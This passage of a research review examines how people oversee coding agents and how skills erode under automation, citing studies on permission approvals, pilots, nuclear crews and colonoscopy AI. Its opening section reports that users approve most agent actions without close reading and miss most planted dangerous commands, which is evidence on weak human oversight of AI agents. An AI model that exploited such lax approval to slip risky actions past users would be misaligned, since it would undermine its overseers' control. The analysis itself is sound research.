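Turning on automatic approval is an explicit decision to stop checking individual actions, but people can also approve by habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Baumann and colleagues found a similar focus on plans. About 15 per cent of interrupted turns ended just as the agent was moving from planning to carrying out the plan, although that step made up 0.1 per cent of its actions.

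People who approve almost every request may still be reading carefully if nearly all the requests are safe. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

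The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The decline within sessions may also partly reflect selection, since people who approve quickly get through more requests. Still, the low overall rate suggests that many people approve actions without reading them closely. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

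In August 2026, Anthropic began making this automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. This makes later logs harder to interpret, because a user who never touches the settings now appears to have delegated approval. Researchers would have to look for people who changed the setting, in either direction.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write do not seem to take more care when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This habit was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems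 involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

### Growing trust or better choice of tasks

One explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that users come to trust an agent as they see it succeed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* says the gradual change suggests this, but adds that people may simply be adjusting the settings to suit a preference for greater independence. Selection may also contribute, because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes a related trend, the growing length of time that Claude Code works without stopping,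 to a combination of users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

Another possibility is that experienced users learn which tasks to hand over. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of developers worked without an agent when that was faster or easier, 51 per cent when they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38 per cent when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. A developer who chooses tasks this way may use automatic approval more often because she now gives the agent only suitable work, even if her trust in it has not changed.

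People could stop using a tool because they lack the skill to direct it, even if they trust it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one instruction led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert in the subject, but about five when the user was a novice. An expert may give clearer instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs help. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other users' sessions. Novices may have given up sooner because they did not know how to redirect the agent, not because they trusted it less. The logs do not show whether they then did the work by hand.

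Much of the difference between novices and experts in actions per instruction seems to come from the circumstances of their work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the AI model family, each step up its five-level expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions. That compounds to about 41 per cent over four steps, compared with an unadjusted difference of about 140 per cent. An AI rated users' expertise from the transcripts, and one of its criteria was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The ratings therefore partly reflect the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

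In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2 per cent. This is some evidence against explaining the variation simply by type of task. But the remaining 70 per cent could include each developer's judgement about which activities suit an agent, as well as measurement error.

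A stronger test would follow the same developers over time, giving them comparable tasks and the same agent at each stage. If they still approved more actions automatically, the increase could not be explained by developers getting better at choosing tasks. Researchers could then plant an agent error and see whether automatic approval fell for every kind of task or only for the kind where the error occurred.

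## How well people perform after the automation is removed

When an operator switches off her aid or it breaks down, she has to do the task herself. To judge whether the aid has made her worse at the task, researchers need to know how well she did it before she had the aid, and how well she would do it now if she had never had the aid.

### The standard design

The standard experiment has three periods. In the first, everyone works by hand. In the second, one group works with the aid while a control group carries on by hand. In the third, the aid is gone and both groups work by hand again, on problems as difficult as those in the first period. The cost of having had the aid is then:

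cost = aided group's change − control group's change

This works for measures where a higher number is worse, such as time or errors. For accuracy, a negative result would indicate worse performance.

Suppose researchers measure how long the oxygen level in a simulated spacecraft stays out of range while people deal with faults. The aided group averages 250 seconds in the first period and 260 in the third. The control group improves from 250 seconds to 200. The cost is:

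(260 − 250) − (200 − 250) = 10 + 50 = 60 seconds

The aided group slowed by only ten seconds, and without a control group a researcher would have taken that as the automation's full effect. But the control group improved by 50 seconds, and the aided group missed that improvement too, so the full effect was 60 seconds. An aided group can also get faster and still improve less than it would have without the automation. If this one had finished at 230 seconds, it would have improved by 20 seconds, 30 less than the control group.

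The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally without an aid. Random assignment makes this reasonable for large groups, but with a dozen people in each, one group may happen to contain more of the faster learners.

Even a sound estimate can't separate harm done by the aid from the effect of missed practice, because the control group practised during the middle period. A third group that did unrelated work during that period could help. If its time rose from 250 seconds to 255, missed practice would account for 55 of the estimated 60 seconds, leaving five for any further effect of the aid.

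### Three causes of a poor return

An operator who takes over in the middle of a fault may not know which valves are open or how full the tanks are. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. The operator can usually recover it quickly by reading the instruments. Schwarz, writing about cars that hand control back to the driver, cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

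After the automation is removed, an operator may be out of practice. She still knows how to trace a fault, but she works slowly and forgets a step until she has traced a few faults. Or she may have lost the skill, so that she can't trace some faults without retraining.

These causes look much the same in the first minute, but they fade at different speeds, so researchers can separate them by testing at different times. The costs below are invented, and each is relative to a control group tested at the same point:

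| When the test takes place | Cost | What can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| At once, in the middle of a fault | 60 seconds | All three causes |
| On a new fault, after time to read the instruments | 40 seconds | Lack of practice and loss of skill |
| After a warm-up of several faults | 15 seconds | Loss of skill |
| After several weeks of manual work | 12 seconds | Loss of skill that ordinary work does not repair |

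In this example, 20 of the 60 seconds came from not knowing the state of the system, 25 from lack of practice and 15 from loss of skill. Most of those last 15 seconds remained after weeks of manual work. Researchers would need different people for each test, because an early test gives people practice for later ones.

A few hours with an aid in a laboratory probably cannot cause a lasting loss of skill. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task and retested 17 of them eight months later, with no practice in between. They did not find the general decline they had expected, although people dealing with complex faults concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others. Poor manual performance after two hours with an aid is therefore more likely to reflect one of the two temporary causes.

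### Experiments that took the aid away

In an influential early experiment, published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. The system then failed. People with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure, and their grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had stopped working things out and were passively taking in the system's output. Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment as support for a medium degree of automation, which keeps the operator partly involved.

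Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) got a different result in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, which compared three kinds of help in an earlier version of the life-support simulation from the Berlin experiments. The first was a computerised guide to finding faults, the second diagnosed the fault and advised on the repair, and the third also carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. The help failed completely on a tenth of the trials.

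Lorenz and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that when the help failed, people used to the advising aid slowed down more in identifying faults than people used to the most automated one. The second group didn't have to carry out repairs while the automation worked, and had used the spare time to examine the fault. This suggests that automating the action can help people keep up with what the system is doing, provided that they use the time to look and the display makes looking easy. However, the fixed veto period and the practice effects mentioned earlier complicate the comparison.

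Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, described earlier, ended with a 40-minute block in which everyone returned to manual work. The three groups that had used an aid diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and did so faster. People who had used the diagnosis-only or advising aid were also considerably better than in the first block at keeping the oxygen level in range during a fault, but those who had used the acting aid were slightly worse. All three groups found the work more demanding without the aid, and the increase was largest for those who had used the acting aid.

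This pattern matches what each group had been practising. With all three aids, people kept tracing faults, because they opened nearly all the readings needed to check a diagnosis. With the first two aids, they also kept stabilising the system by hand. Only the acting aid did the stabilising for them, and stabilising was the skill that got worse. Lack of recent practice is therefore a plausible explanation. Poor situation awareness is less plausible, since the last block began after a short break and with new faults, so nobody had to take over a problem halfway through. Comparing the first and last faults of the block would show whether stabilising improved as people warmed up.

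Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. The difference was only just statistically significant, and they obtained it by combining the two groups with less automated aids. Their analysis also left out the control group, which had worked by hand throughout, so it estimates how much the acting aid worsened performance after its removal compared with the other aids, not compared with having no aid.

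### Eighteen experiments combined

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another researcher. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA" in the title). According to the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, a higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

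The experiments measured performance in seconds, errors and other units, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. They ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, and gave two aids the same rank if the difference in performance was not statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. It is 1 when more automation always goes with better performance and −1 when it always goes with worse:

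tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

Manzey and colleagues' return block is an example, with three aids that form three pairs. The diagnosis-only and advising aids tie on performance. In the other two pairs, the acting aid has more automation but worse performance, so automation and performance rank in opposite orders. With no pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, the correlation is (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82. It would be the same whether people who had used the acting aid were ten seconds worse or a hundred, so an effect that the researchers called weak enters the meta-analysis as a strong correlation.

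The correlation between degree of automation and routine performance averaged 0.509 across 16 experiments. The correlation between degree of automation and performance after a return to manual work averaged −0.337 across nine experiments. Five of the nine showed worse performance after more automation, three showed no relation, and one showed the opposite. The average was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only in a one-sided test, which can detect harm but not benefit. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The direction of the effect is credible, but the evidence is thin and provides little information about its size.

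### A boundary between analysing and choosing

The meta-analysis also proposed that the trade-off becomes much steeper when aids go from gathering or analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. In six experiments that compared aids on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90.

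People remember things better when they have produced them themselves than when they have only read them. This may explain why operators who choose each repair themselves cope better when the aid fails. They have to think about the state of the plant to choose a repair, but they can approve the aid's choice without working out the plant's state themselves.

The figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the Berlin laboratory. In the experiment just described, people whose aid recommended actions returned to manual work as well as people whose aid only named the fault. Performance dropped only when the aid also carried out the actions, one stage later than the proposed boundary. The other experiment, the study of sleep-deprived students, compared a diagnosis-only aid with one that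 acted. It skipped the stage in between, so it can't locate the boundary. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, people returned to manual work better after using an aid that acted than after using one that advised.

Designers can draw the more cautious conclusion that people who may have to take over a task should keep doing the parts they would take over. This follows from the practice explanation, wherever the boundary lies.

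### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Across the four, the correlations between automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which show no pattern. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people returned to manual work, and it found no relation between that and the degree of automation.

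Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures, with different degrees of automation, in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

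Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test because the aid, a computerised system that helped crews work through procedures, never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant failed, and the crews still had the aid while they dealt with it. More help from a working aid might well make a plant failure easier to manage.

They also object to the measure of situation awareness. The researchers asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. It had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

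The first objection is decisive on returning to manual work, because nobody in the study did so. The result is still evidence against the broader claim that more automation generally leaves professionals less aware of what is happening. Wickens and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far the effect applies outside the laboratory. Their meta-analysis cannot settle this, because its evidence on professionals returning to manual work comes from the one study of controllers.

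### Airline pilots

Pilots use automation for years, so they could lose skills in a way that students in a two-hour session could not. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report for the US Navy from the early 1990s, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues repeat a 1985 warning that automation may weaken a pilot's ability to return to manual control.

In a study published in 2014, Casner and others tested how well 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation removed. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more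 while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The study had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation and no group of similar pilots who had never used it, so it cannot show how much of the weakness came from lost skill. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. But general rustiness or poor ability would probably have affected their handling of the controls too. This suggests that airlines should not judge manual skill by handling alone, because a pilot who flies smoothly by hand may still lose track of where she is.

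### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software switched on or off according to the date, so endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

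The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

This is the aided group's change alone, because there was no control group to compare it with. If detection had also fallen by four points at similar centres without AI, exposure would account for two points of the decline instead of six. In the reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload might explain the decline, since the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues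 attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This may also have changed the kind of patient they saw.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and endoscopists found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but 15 per cent of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but adjusting for such broad age groups may not remove the whole effect of the age difference.

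The results with AI add to the doubt about whether the endoscopists lost skill. After AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with it and 22.4 per cent without it, compared with 28.4 per cent before. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain would have raised 28.4 per cent to about 34. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists were searching less well even with the software's help. A busier clinic could lower both rates without any loss of skill.

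Budzyń and colleagues also infer from these numbers that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of detection software. The trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same endoscopists, and using AI may make these doctors worse on the days without it. In the Polish centres, AI appears to add about three points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to subtract about three compared with the months before AI was introduced.

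Even if the AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suggest that endoscopists had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which would be a change in effort rather than skill. They could not test this because they had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, the stage at which they inspect the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063).

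### A trial that removed the AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study when it looked for direct evidence of deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since reported a trial at three Norwegian clinics that followed 13 endoscopists through three periods: before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The measure was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

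| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its level before the AI was introduced. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). This figure isn't adjusted for differences between patients. Their median age was 61 in the last period, up from 56, and older patients are more likely to have polyps.

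Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may disappear once people no longer expect help. This fits a change in effort better than a lasting loss of skill, but other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under five millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to small ones. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI, which may mean they never relied on it much.

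The trial also does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced group, the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, almost as large a drop as the Polish one. The results for the inexperienced group are uncertain as well, because three of its seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI.

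There was again no control group, which matters most for the inexperienced endoscopists. The midpoints of their first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, and people who are still learning should improve over that time. If similar trainees without AI would have gained five points, a result of no change would hide a five-point shortfall.

However, learning with AI does not necessarily hold trainees back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

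### Students and programmers without their chatbot

Some trials of generative AI have the control group that the colonoscopy studies lack. In a field experiment that Bastani and others published in 2025, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in class and then took an exam without AI. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, and pupils who had used the hints scored about the same as those without AI.

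These pupils were still learning the skill, so they missed an improvement rather than losing an ability they already had, as in the invented oxygen example. The ordinary chatbot would give them answers, so they could complete the exercises without learning how to do them. The version with hints shows that the harm depends on what the aid leaves people to do.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar disadvantage among 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant for the coding tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The quiz tested whether people understood the library and could read and debug code that used it, so the scores do not directly show how well they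 would have written code without AI.

The evidence looks different for tasks that people can already do. In four online experiments with more than 3,500 participants, published in 2025, Suqing Wu and others had people do a work task, such as writing an email, with or without a chatbot, and then do another task alone. The chatbot improved performance on the first task, but the benefit did not carry over to the second. People who had used it also reported less intrinsic motivation and more boredom when they then worked alone. Boredom could lower effort without reducing ability, much as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened to the endoscopists.

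All three studies tested people soon after they had used the AI, so they cannot show whether the effects last. They also provide little evidence about programmers who have delegated most of their coding for a year. To study such programmers, researchers could randomly assign experienced developers to work with or without an agent for several months, then give everyone the same unaided tasks on the first day after the agent is removed, after a week of manual work and a month later. A gap between the groups that closed within the week would suggest a lack of practice, while one that remained after a month would suggest a loss of skill.
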